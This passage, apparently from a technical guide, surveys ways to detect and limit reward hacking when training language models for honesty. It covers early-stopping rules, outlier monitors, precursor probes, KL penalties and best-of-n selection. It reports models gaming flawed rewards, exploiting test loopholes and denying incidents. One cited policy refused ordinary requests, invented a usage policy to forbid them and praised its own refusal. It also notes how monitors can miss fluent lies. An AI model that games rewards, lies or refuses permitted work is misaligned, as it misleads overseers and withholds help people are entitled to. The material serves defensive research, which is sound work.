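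The possible occupancy measures fill a region with flat sides. A policy reaches a side when the probability of some action falls to zero. Away from the sides, training that raises the proxy as fast as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the target rises too if θ is below 90°. At a side, the policy can't keep moving in that direction, so it moves along the side in a direction that still raises the proxy, which can lower the target.

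It may keep rising past several sides, but each new side bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

### The angle-based rule

Let φ be the angle between the direction of movement and the proxy. The target may lie up to θ further away, so it can fall if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is its norm (the length of its vector) times cos φ. The target is therefore at risk exactly when that gain is below sin θ times the norm. The rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which the next step would give

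(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) · ‖proxy‖,

where J is the proxy return. The pseudocode in the 2023 version of the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the corollary that states it.

The policy at this stopping point has the best worst case of any on the path if the gain per unit of movement only shrinks, as it does when training follows the steepest path. If the gain can grow again, the rule may stop training at a worse point, but the target still can't have fallen.

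For a two-dimensional example, suppose half the questions to the honesty team's model concern incidents and half are routine. Let x be the probability that the model reports an incident, and y the probability that it adds a heavy caveat to a routine answer. The average proxy score is 2x + y. The target is 2x − y, because needless caveats mislead staff about how certain the facts are. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) are about 53° apart. Distances in x and y are a constant multiple of distances between occupancy measures, and the constant cancels out of the rule.

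| Policy | x | y | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Where training reaches the side | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| End of training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Training first raises x and y together. Once the model reports every incident, x can't rise further and only adding caveats raises the score. The proxy's gain per unit of movement then drops from 2.24, its norm, to 1. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or about 1.79. The gain is now below it, so the rule stops training at the side, where the target is highest.

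If the team had assumed θ = 20°, the threshold would have been about 0.76. Training would have continued to the end and left the target below its starting value. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed θ is smaller than the true angle, the target can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

A cautious θ can also stop training too early. Suppose the caveats were mildly useful and the target were 2x + 0.5y. Full training would then raise the target by 1.25, but a team that kept θ at 53° would stop after a gain of 0.9 and miss 28% of the improvement.

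### What the rule cost in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of reward functions, treated one as the target, and mixed the two in different proportions to get proxies at a range of angles. Because they had built both rewards, they could calculate θ exactly.

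Without the rule, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With the rule, it never fell in any case with a usable result, though numerical errors left 320 cases without one. The rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, but some cases in every type of environment lost nearly all the reward.

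In about four out of five cases the target never fell, so stopping early in those cases could only lose reward or make no difference. When the target did fall, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted implies that the rule increased reward on average if the fall exceeded about 21% of the target's possible range, though individual cases varied a lot around that line. The rule therefore suits a team for which a decline is much worse than a missed improvement. It also lost less reward when θ was small, which is another reason to start with a good proxy.

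### Why θ is hard to estimate for a language model

If a model gives one answer to one prompt, and the whole answer counts as a single action, cos θ is the correlation between proxy and target across all possible answers. Each possible answer counts equally, however unlikely the model is to write it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so the angle depends mostly on how gibberish scores on the proxy and target.

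Sampling from the reference policy gives a different number. In the toy model, the correlation across the reference policy's outputs is 0.66, which suggests an angle of about 49°. Hacks are only a thousandth of those outputs, but if they made up 2.5% of all possible outputs, the correlation with every possible output weighted equally would be zero and θ would be 90°. At that angle, even the first training step might not improve the target.

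Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection under *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the post that introduces the paper. One argued that the usual problem is extremal Goodhart, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. A member of the research team replied that such a proxy only seems close to the target on typical behaviour, and that the two would be far apart when measured by the paper's angle. This defends the theorem well, but it means that a proxy's record on typical behaviour is weak evidence about θ.

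Another commenter guessed that the rule would stop too early to be useful, because some conceivable target always gets worse. A reply pointed out that a bound on the angle excludes the most perverse targets, but the worry is reasonable for a weak proxy. At an angle of 49°, the rule ends training once the proxy's gain per unit of movement has fallen a quarter below its initial value.

The distance between policies is also hard to measure. Nobody can list a language model's occupancy measure in full, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that estimates from samples may be noisy and take a lot of compute. A third objection on LessWrong was that language-model training probably looks nothing like steepest ascent. This casts doubt on the geometric explanation of why language models over-optimize, but it matters less for the rule, because the inequality holds for any two policies, regardless of how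 training got from one to the other.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest judging θ from how the proxy was trained and on how much data, or estimating it directly where experts can assess the target. They also propose using the theorem to decide when to gather more information about the target, which may be the most practical use for the honesty team. If the proxy's gains shrink while the policy keeps changing, the team can pause and label some of the new answers, even without a trustworthy value for θ.

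### Outliers in a reward model

Hacked answers often look unlike anything the reference policy writes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses this difference to build a warning statistic, following an earlier index from *InfoRM* (2024). InfoRM is a reward model that compresses each answer into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training rewards vectors that predict human preferences and penalizes them for carrying other information.

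The statistic compares a checkpoint's answers with the reference policy's answers in four steps:

1. Compute the vectors of many reference answers, and find their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new answer with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), which measures distance in each direction relative to the reference answers' usual spread.
3. Call the answer an outlier if a normal distribution would put fewer than 1% of reference answers that far out.
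4. Report the share of outliers, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

With 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 for reference answers, and the cutoff is about 168. In training runs on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than other answers.

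The Llama2-7B early-stopping experiment used this statistic to detect hacking, and its model beat one trained with a KL penalty. An ordinary reward model supplied the reward, and InfoRM served only as the monitor. The comparison covered general instructions and helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty did little good. Against a common opponent on the helpfulness prompts, the penalized model lost 64% of comparisons and won 10%, while the unpenalized one lost 59% and won 14%. On harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common, the penalty cut losses from 64% to 35% and raised wins from 8% to 28%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that outlier-guided stopping would beat a KL penalty in safety training.

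The statistic can miss the failures an honesty team cares about most. GPT-4 checked for repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, three kinds of hacking that make an answer look odd. A fluent lie may look normal. In the earlier example, the reference policy already denied the incident 40% of the time, so a model that learned to deny it more often would produce few outliers.

A change along a single direction is also easy to miss among 128 dimensions. If training shifted every answer by two standard deviations in one direction, the outlier share would rise only from 1% to about 2%. A shift of five standard deviations would raise it to about 21%, whether the answers had become more or less honest. The statistic measures how unfamiliar the answers are, and a successful safety intervention also produces unfamiliar answers.

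The outlier warning requires an InfoRM-style reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal vectors did not reliably correspond to hacking. The outlier share also stops being an independent check if the team penalizes the distance used to identify outliers during training, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes.

### A precursor to reward hacking

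Outliers appear once the model's answers have changed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for an earlier signal. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They used a complete set of tests as the gold measure.

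At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and what mechanism would explain a mismatch. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The precursor score is the share of programs for which all three replies got at least 4.

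The score passed 0.35 near training step 124, before sustained hacking began near step 164. Sustained hacking means a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations. The score also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores averaged a 37% hacking rate 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. When Beigi and colleagues removed the related patterns from the model's internal activity, hacking fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the score did not rise before hacking merely by coincidence.

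The 40-step lead is measured to the onset of sustained hacking, but the pass rate on the complete tests had already peaked near step 100, about 24 steps before the score reached 0.35. A team that stopped at the warning would have had to return to an earlier checkpoint to recover the peak. Beigi and colleagues also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and a team starting a new run wouldn't know which value to use.

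A high score shows that the model can explain the loophole, not that the model is using it. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the gold reward, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. Used as a stopping signal, the score would have kept raising a false alarm. It was still informative about risk, because hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps of restoring the flawed reward, compared with 164 steps the first time. A capable model might be able to explain how to fool an honesty classifier before any training against it, in which case the score would start high and give no warning.

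The method also needs examples of successful hacks with trustworthy labels. The honesty team could collect answers that deny an incident recorded in the notes but still pass its classifier. But a model could still start lying in a new way without raising the score on those examples. Beigi and colleagues tested only coding tasks with loopholes they had chosen. Their method also asks the model questions, which a model that has learned to deceive may not answer candidly. Reading the model's internal activity relies less on its candor, and in their runs it gave the signal a few steps earlier.

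Other monitors give early warning within a single answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its finished answer. These signs can help a system interrupt a bad answer, but they don't show that a training run is about to go wrong. The classifiers that detect them may also become unreliable as training changes the model, and that change is unavoidable when they are used to decide when to stop training.

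### Acting on a warning

Each of these signals can rise for harmless reasons, so it is better to pause a run after a warning than to end it. Suppose the team scores 1,000 answers at each checkpoint and the number of outliers rises from 10 to 50. At three minutes each, one person can read all 50 in two and a half hours. If most are accurate incident reports of a kind the reference policy rarely wrote, training can resume. If they are evasive or repetitive, the team can go back to a checkpoint from well before the rise. The true baseline rate of outliers may not be 1%, because real vectors only roughly follow a normal distribution, so the team should measure it on fresh answers from the reference policy.

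The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence than a warning, because ordinary-looking lies and new loopholes can leave both the outlier share and the precursor score unchanged. The team therefore also needs a limit that doesn't depend on noticing a problem, such as a maximum KL divergence fixed before the run.

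## Setting a KL penalty or a KL budget

A limit on KL divergence can restrain a model even when nobody has noticed a problem, and it doesn't require measuring the target during training. With either a penalty or a fixed budget, the team has to decide how tight the limit should be.

### The penalized objective and its solution

With a penalty, training maximizes

E[U(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where U is the proxy score and the average is over the policy's own outputs. To find the best policy, treat the probability of each output as a variable and add a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

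U(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + μ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, shows that the objective can also be written as β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Every policy other than π* therefore does worse.

*GARDO* (2025) points out that the odds between two outputs under π* are their odds under the reference policy times e^((U₁ − U₂)/β). Suppose the honesty team's reference policy is honest 60% of the time and the classifier scores honest answers one point higher than lies. With β = 1, the odds of honesty rise from 1.5 to 4.1, which makes the model honest 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, it is honest 92% of the time. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the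 proxy.

A pass-or-fail classifier gives a different result. Suppose the reference policy gives 60 honest answers and 40 lies, and the classifier passes every honest answer and a tenth of the lies. All 64 passing answers get the same score, so π* raises their probabilities by the same factor, and about 6% of the answers that pass are lies whatever β is. The penalty stops training from favouring undetected lies over honest answers, but it also stops training from improving on the reference policy's ratio of the two. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training reduced the share of hacks among accepted answers, but raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings the same kind of training greatly increased hacking, and a pull towards the reference ratio would help there.

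### The penalty in the toy model

In the toy model, a thousandth of the reference policy's outputs are hacks with a proxy score of 8 and a target value of −5. Reweighting by e^(U/β) gives ordinary outputs an average target of 1/β and a total weight of 0.999 · e^(1/β²), while hacks have a total weight of 0.001 · e^(8/β). The average target is therefore

[0.999 · e^(1/β²) · (1/β) − 0.005 · e^(8/β)] / [0.999 · e^(1/β²) + 0.001 · e^(8/β)].

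This peaks at only 0.29, with β near 2.3. Best-of-n reaches 1.27 on the same proxy.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, and it can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. Reweighting also uses the size of the scores, and it multiplies the probability of a hack, relative to an output that scores zero, by e^(8/β). That factor is about 32 at β = 2.3 and nearly 3,000 at β = 1, where more than half of the outputs are hacks. The team has to keep β high to limit hacks, but a high β barely improves the ordinary outputs.

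Clipping the proxy at 4, so that every higher score counts as 4, removes most of this disadvantage. Only about one in 430 ordinary outputs scores above 4, so the clipped proxy still ranks nearly all of them correctly. The hack's factor falls to e^(4/β), so the team can use a much lower β.

| Method | Best setting | Average target | KL divergence | Share of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, original proxy | β ≈ 2.3 | 0.29 | 0.24 nats | 2.6% |
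| KL penalty, proxy clipped at 4 | β ≈ 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.6 nats | 7% |
| Best-of-n | n ≈ 43 | 1.27 | 2.8 nats | 4% |

Clipping also makes a badly chosen β less dangerous. At β = 0.5, the original proxy produces 99% hacks, while the clipped proxy gives an average target of 1.07. A team can choose the clipping point from the spread of the reference policy's scores, without having seen a hack. But the clipped optimum contains more hacks than the unclipped one, because its ordinary outputs improve enough to outweigh them. If a single hack could do serious damage, the average target is the wrong thing to maximize.

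### Fixed coefficients, controllers and hard budgets

The simplest choice is a fixed β. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for training on human feedback. The toy model's β of 2.3 is far above that range, but its scores are on a different scale. The training algorithm can also change the scale. GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt, often divides the answers' rewards by their standard deviation. A fixed β then imposes a weaker penalty, measured in units of the original score, on prompts whose answers have similar scores.

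The team can get a first estimate of β without training. It can score several thousand answers from the reference policy on both the proxy and a held-out measure, then weight each answer by e^(U/β). For each β it tries, the weighted average of the held-out measure predicts what π* would achieve. With 3,000 answers, the prediction becomes unreliable well before the KL divergence reaches 8 nats (the logarithm of 3,000), because a handful of answers then have most of the total weight.

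For larger divergences, a short run without a penalty can help in choosing the penalty coefficient, β. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the gain in proxy score is c · √KL, the penalized objective is highest at KL = (c/(2β))², so a team that wants to end near K nats can try β = c/(2√K). With c = 1.2 and K = 9, β is 0.2. Halving β would quadruple the divergence, so small changes to β can matter a lot.

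A controller adjusts β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. Lambert describes the one that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, in early work on training language models from human feedback. At each update it computes the relative error

e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target,

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. The controller reacts slowly, though. It can raise β by at most 2% per update, so doubling β takes 35 updates. With one update per step, β could have grown by less than 50% in the 20 or so steps that Prime Intellect's rewarded word took to spread. A controller also lowers β when the policy is below its target, which pushes the policy to use divergence it may not need. A team that wants a ceiling should let the controller raise β but not lower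 it below its starting value.

A hard budget rules out any policy beyond K nats. An ideal optimizer can reach the same policies with a penalty, because the best policy within a budget is also π* for some β. The two methods differ when a hack scores unexpectedly high on the proxy. If the toy model's hack scored 16 instead of 8, hacks would make up nearly half of the outputs with β fixed at 2.3, because a large enough score can outweigh any penalty. A budget of 0.24 nats would keep them at or below about 7% whatever they scored.

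In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) chose a hard KL budget because a fixed penalty failed to restrain the agent once it had found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. They built a policy network that takes the budget as an input and can't exceed it, then raised the budget gradually during training.

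A KL budget is therefore better when the team worries about extreme proxy scores, and a fixed β is easier to implement when scores are bounded. To help choose the budget K, the team can use both the limit set by the preference data and the ln(1/q) nats that a yes-or-no property needs.

### Penalties compared with early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. They trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, at the value an unpenalized run had at the same divergence. Penalized runs had higher proxy scores at a given divergence but no measurable gain in the gold score, so the gap between the two was wider.

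They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the original policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why.

Later evidence also mostly suggests that a penalty doesn't correct the direction of training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and scores from a stronger gold judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement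 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a 1-billion-parameter summarization model. Higher values kept the policy closer to its reference but also limited exploration. Suppressing updates where the reward model was unreliable produced a higher peak gold score at a moderate divergence.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change in the answer greatly changes the score. Their method penalizes large gradients to favour flatter regions, and it outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments with reward models, rules and language model judges. Their theory covers only sharp peaks, so the policy could still learn a broad class of lies that all score well.

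The best evidence for a KL penalty comes from the harmlessness comparisons described earlier. Their baseline was a run with no penalty and no early stopping, so they don't contradict Gao and colleagues.

If the two methods give the same result, early stopping takes less compute to tune, because saved checkpoints from one run cover a range of divergences, while each value of β requires its own run. A penalty is more useful as a safeguard between evaluations, or when nobody trusts the held-out measure enough to use it to choose a checkpoint.

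### How much harm fits within a small divergence

KL divergence gives one absolute guarantee, which is that an output with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. Language models give almost every text some probability, so the guarantee rarely applies. For a failure with probability p under the reference policy and q under the new one, the divergence must be at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

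The table gives the highest q that each budget allows.

| KL budget | Failure that was 1 in 1,000 | Failure that was 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% |

Raising honesty from 60% to 90% takes 0.23 nats, which is also enough to make a one-in-a-thousand failure happen about 7% of the time. To guarantee that such a failure stays below 1%, the team would have to limit the budget to about 0.014 nats, which is too small for the honesty improvement, so they can't get both from a KL limit alone. These are worst cases, and training reaches them only if the proxy rewards the failure. With a heavy-tailed proxy error, though, even a tiny budget allows an arbitrarily high proxy score.

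An average KL can also hide large changes on a few prompts. If a policy diverges by 20 nats on one prompt in a hundred and doesn't change on the rest, the average is only 0.2 nats. So the honesty team should measure KL separately on questions about incidents, where the model has an incentive to lie.

Different methods can carry different risks at the same KL divergence. In the toy model, best-of-n does best at 2.8 nats. With the original proxy, the penalized optimum at the same divergence averages about −1.6, because 43% of its outputs are hacks. It has the highest proxy score possible at that divergence, and it gets there by raising the probability of hacks, which adds the most proxy score per nat.

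The KL penalty also does little to stop a model from giving up a behaviour altogether. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* studies models that lose points for wrong answers and may decline to answer. If the reference policy declines 5% of the time, a policy that always declines has a KL divergence from it of ln(20), or about 3 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.15 points, so always declining can beat the reference policy whenever the reference policy's answers lose more than 0.15 points on average. Penalizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), would keep some answers, because it would become infinite if the policy stopped answering. An honesty proxy that punishes lies heavily could cause the same collapse, since a model can avoid lying by never answering.

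The penalty also keeps the model close to the reference policy's faults. If the reference policy denies incidents 40% of the time, the model incurs a larger KL penalty for honesty and a smaller one for denial than it would with a more honest reference. If the reference policy was deceptive in ways nobody had noticed, staying close to it would preserve the deception. The team may do better to train first on honest demonstrations and use the resulting model as the reference.

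A reply to the forum question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* raises a similar doubt about long tasks. The writer suspects that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. The table supports this, because choosing between two plausible plans can take less than a nat of KL divergence.

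### When the reference policy is a learned imitator

Cohen and colleagues make a deeper objection. Developers would like to keep a model close to people they trust, but they have only a model that predicts what such people would write. A policy can be close to the predictor and infinitely far from the people. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the predictor is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

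The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives more weight to those that can be written as shorter programs. The argument has four steps.

1. Something happens that has never happened before in the imitator's data.
2. For every explanation that fits the past, there is another that agrees with it so far but switches to pursuing high reward once this event occurs. The past data can't tell them apart.
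3. If describing the event, the reward and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second explanation keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
4. A policy that acts out the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats, however long it then continues.

A switch that takes 30 bits to describe would use about 21 nats of the KL budget. More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

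They looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a trained policy wrote the teacher's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were, and Mixtral was also the reference policy. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used most of its KL budget at the start. Continuing the silence added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral predicts more silence after a run of silence.

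Policies with a 10-nat budget did the same thing less consistently. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the untrained model's teaching was preferred 85% of the time over that of the 10-nat policies and 89% of the time over that of the 20-nat policies. Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower KL per token, but empty replies were about as common at 10 nats and more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit total KL rather than KL per token.

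The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to switch a predictor into a simple, unusual pattern. It doesn't show that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theory assumes, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the models were too weak to exhibit the full failure. The theory's ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, and the experiment's sentiment score is an easy proxy to exploit because it gives half marks for silence.

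One commenter on the LessWrong post by Cohen and colleagues questioned whether imitation is the weak point, arguing that if a situation is familiar enough to extrapolate past rewards to it, one can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards can be extrapolated further, because people would reward curing malaria even if it took steps they would not take themselves. This seems right for ambitious tasks, but it also means that a tight KL limit would block some of the methods that make such tasks achievable.

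A third comment compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The commenter suggested penalizing divergence at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of a whole text. A conversation in which both sides stay silent would then look unlikely in summary, even though each token looked likely. The idea is promising for long tasks, but the commenter noted that someone would need to test whether summaries of bad outputs are improbable.

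Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible explanation assigns to it. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible explanations, a policy within K nats of this cautious reference is also within K nats of the demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute the reference policy for a large model. The honesty team could roughly approximate it by training several imitators and sending a question to a person when the imitators disagree.

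### Reasoning models and the disappearing penalty

Many developers of reasoning models no longer use a KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open Chinese model, says its developers removed the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. The model card for Ai2's *tmax 9b* (2026), an agent that works in a computer terminal, lists a KL coefficient of zero. Lambert, who worked on that project, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

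Others keep a penalty only at the start. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training a model to write database queries, with β set to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Without any penalty, the model's outputs lost most of their variety within 40 steps and its accuracy stopped improving early. The penalty was meant to preserve exploration, and it was removed before a policy would usually have moved far enough to exploit a flawed reward.

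Developers have a good reason to drop the KL penalty when training on mathematics and programming. A program can check many of the answers, so the reward is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and better reasoning may require a large departure from the original policy. Newer recipes still limit divergence, but from the version of the model that generated the training answers. This corrects for delays and numerical differences between the systems that generate answers and those that update the weights. It does not stop the model from drifting far from its starting point over thousands of updates.

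Reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones with a low KL divergence from the original. This helps the model keep its old abilities but protects much less against reward hacking, since the smallest change that achieves a high proxy score may be a hack.

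The reasons for dropping the penalty don't apply to safety proxies, which are usually learned classifiers or judges. Ackermann and colleagues warn that training without it risks reward hacking with both kinds of reward. Liu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they used no penalty and trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring. One policy learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge scored these answers highly. Liu and colleagues tested penalties only with judges that didn't reason, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have prevented this.

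A team that adds an honesty reward to a modern reasoning recipe may therefore have no limit on divergence from the original model unless it adds one. It could apply a KL penalty only to the prompts that the honesty classifier scores, and not to the mathematics problems. Because both kinds of training change the same weights, the team should still measure divergence on the honesty prompts throughout the run. The strength of the penalty also helped determine whether Cundy and Gleave's models became honest or evasive, so the team shouldn't copy a value of zero from a recipe designed for checkable answers.

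## Capping how hard candidates are selected

The honesty team could also leave the model's weights unchanged and use its classifier only to choose among answers. The number of candidates limits in advance how far the system can move from the reference policy. Selection can't teach the model new ways to lie, though it can make the model's existing lies more common.

### Best-of-n and quantilizers

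The best of n candidates has a proxy rank below u (where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest) only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. That gives the density n·u^(n−1) used earlier, and the KL divergence is its average logarithm:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n under best-of-n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is an upper limit on the KL divergence, so a team that relies on it may overestimate the divergence but won't underestimate it. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For long answers, where two samples are rarely identical, the formula is nearly exact.

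A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output in the top fraction q by 1/q and never picks the rest, so its KL divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/q). To approximate one with q = 0.02, a system can draw 1,000 answers and pick at random from the 20 with the highest scores. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and best-of-n has a similar limit of n.

The table compares the two methods on the toy model, with q = 1/n.

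| n or 1/q | Best-of-n: KL | Average target | Hacks | Quantilizer: KL | Average target | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.18 | 1% |
| 50 | 2.9 | 1.27 | 5% | 3.9 | 1.39 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.13 | 10% | 4.6 | 1.22 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | −2.3 | 63% | 6.9 | −5 | 100% |

The quantilizer's average target value peaks at about 1.40, when q is near 1/39, while best-of-n never gets above 1.27. Best-of-n sometimes draws a poor batch and returns a mediocre answer, whereas a quantilizer always picks from the top fraction. The quantilizer needs many more samples, though, and does worse when q is too small. At q = 1/1,000, the top fraction contains only hacks, so picking at random from it doesn't help.

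### Ranks and raw scores

Both methods do much better here than the KL-penalized optimum, which averages at most 0.29 on the same proxy because it responds to how high a hack scores. Exponential reweighting alone doesn't cause this problem, since a policy that multiplies each output's probability by e^(43u), where u is the output's rank, behaves almost exactly like best-of-43. A hack at the top rank then has little advantage over a good output just below it.

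Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λUᵢ), where Uᵢ is its proxy score. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ the method is ordinary best-of-n. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes both methods as approximations to the KL-penalized optimum. This is accurate for soft best-of-n with many candidates and β = 1/λ, so soft selection on raw scores also has the optimum's weakness. With 1,000 candidates in the toy model, the best λ gives an average target value of about 0.3, which is far better than the −2.3 from ordinary best-of-1,000 but much worse than the result from ordinary best-of-43.

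Researchers disagree about whether best-of-n is a good method even when n is well chosen. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures success by the average target score and constructs cases where best-of-n falls short of a good policy by at least about 0.17 · ε · √n, where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. An error of ε√n on a fraction 1/n of outputs adds only ε² to the mean squared error, but when n is large, best-of-n draws at least one such output 63% of the time.

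Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when success is measured by win rate, which is how often the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the reference policy. For this result, they judge the proxy by how often it picks the better of two typical answers rather than by its squared error, because multiplying all its scores by ten would change the squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects.

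For safety, the average target value is usually the better measure, because a win rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. In the toy model, the win rate peaks at about 85%, near n = 50. If a hack's target value were −50 instead of −5, the win rate would not change, but the average target value would peak near n = 7.

Even when performance is measured by win rate, setting n too high leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalizes a policy for making outputs more than M times as likely as the reference policy does, and they prove that its performance doesn't decay as n grows. A quantilizer enforces the same kind of limit as a hard rule.

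### The quantilizer guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for agents whose goals leave out something their operators care about. The main result, summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, is that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the reference distribution. For one that picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

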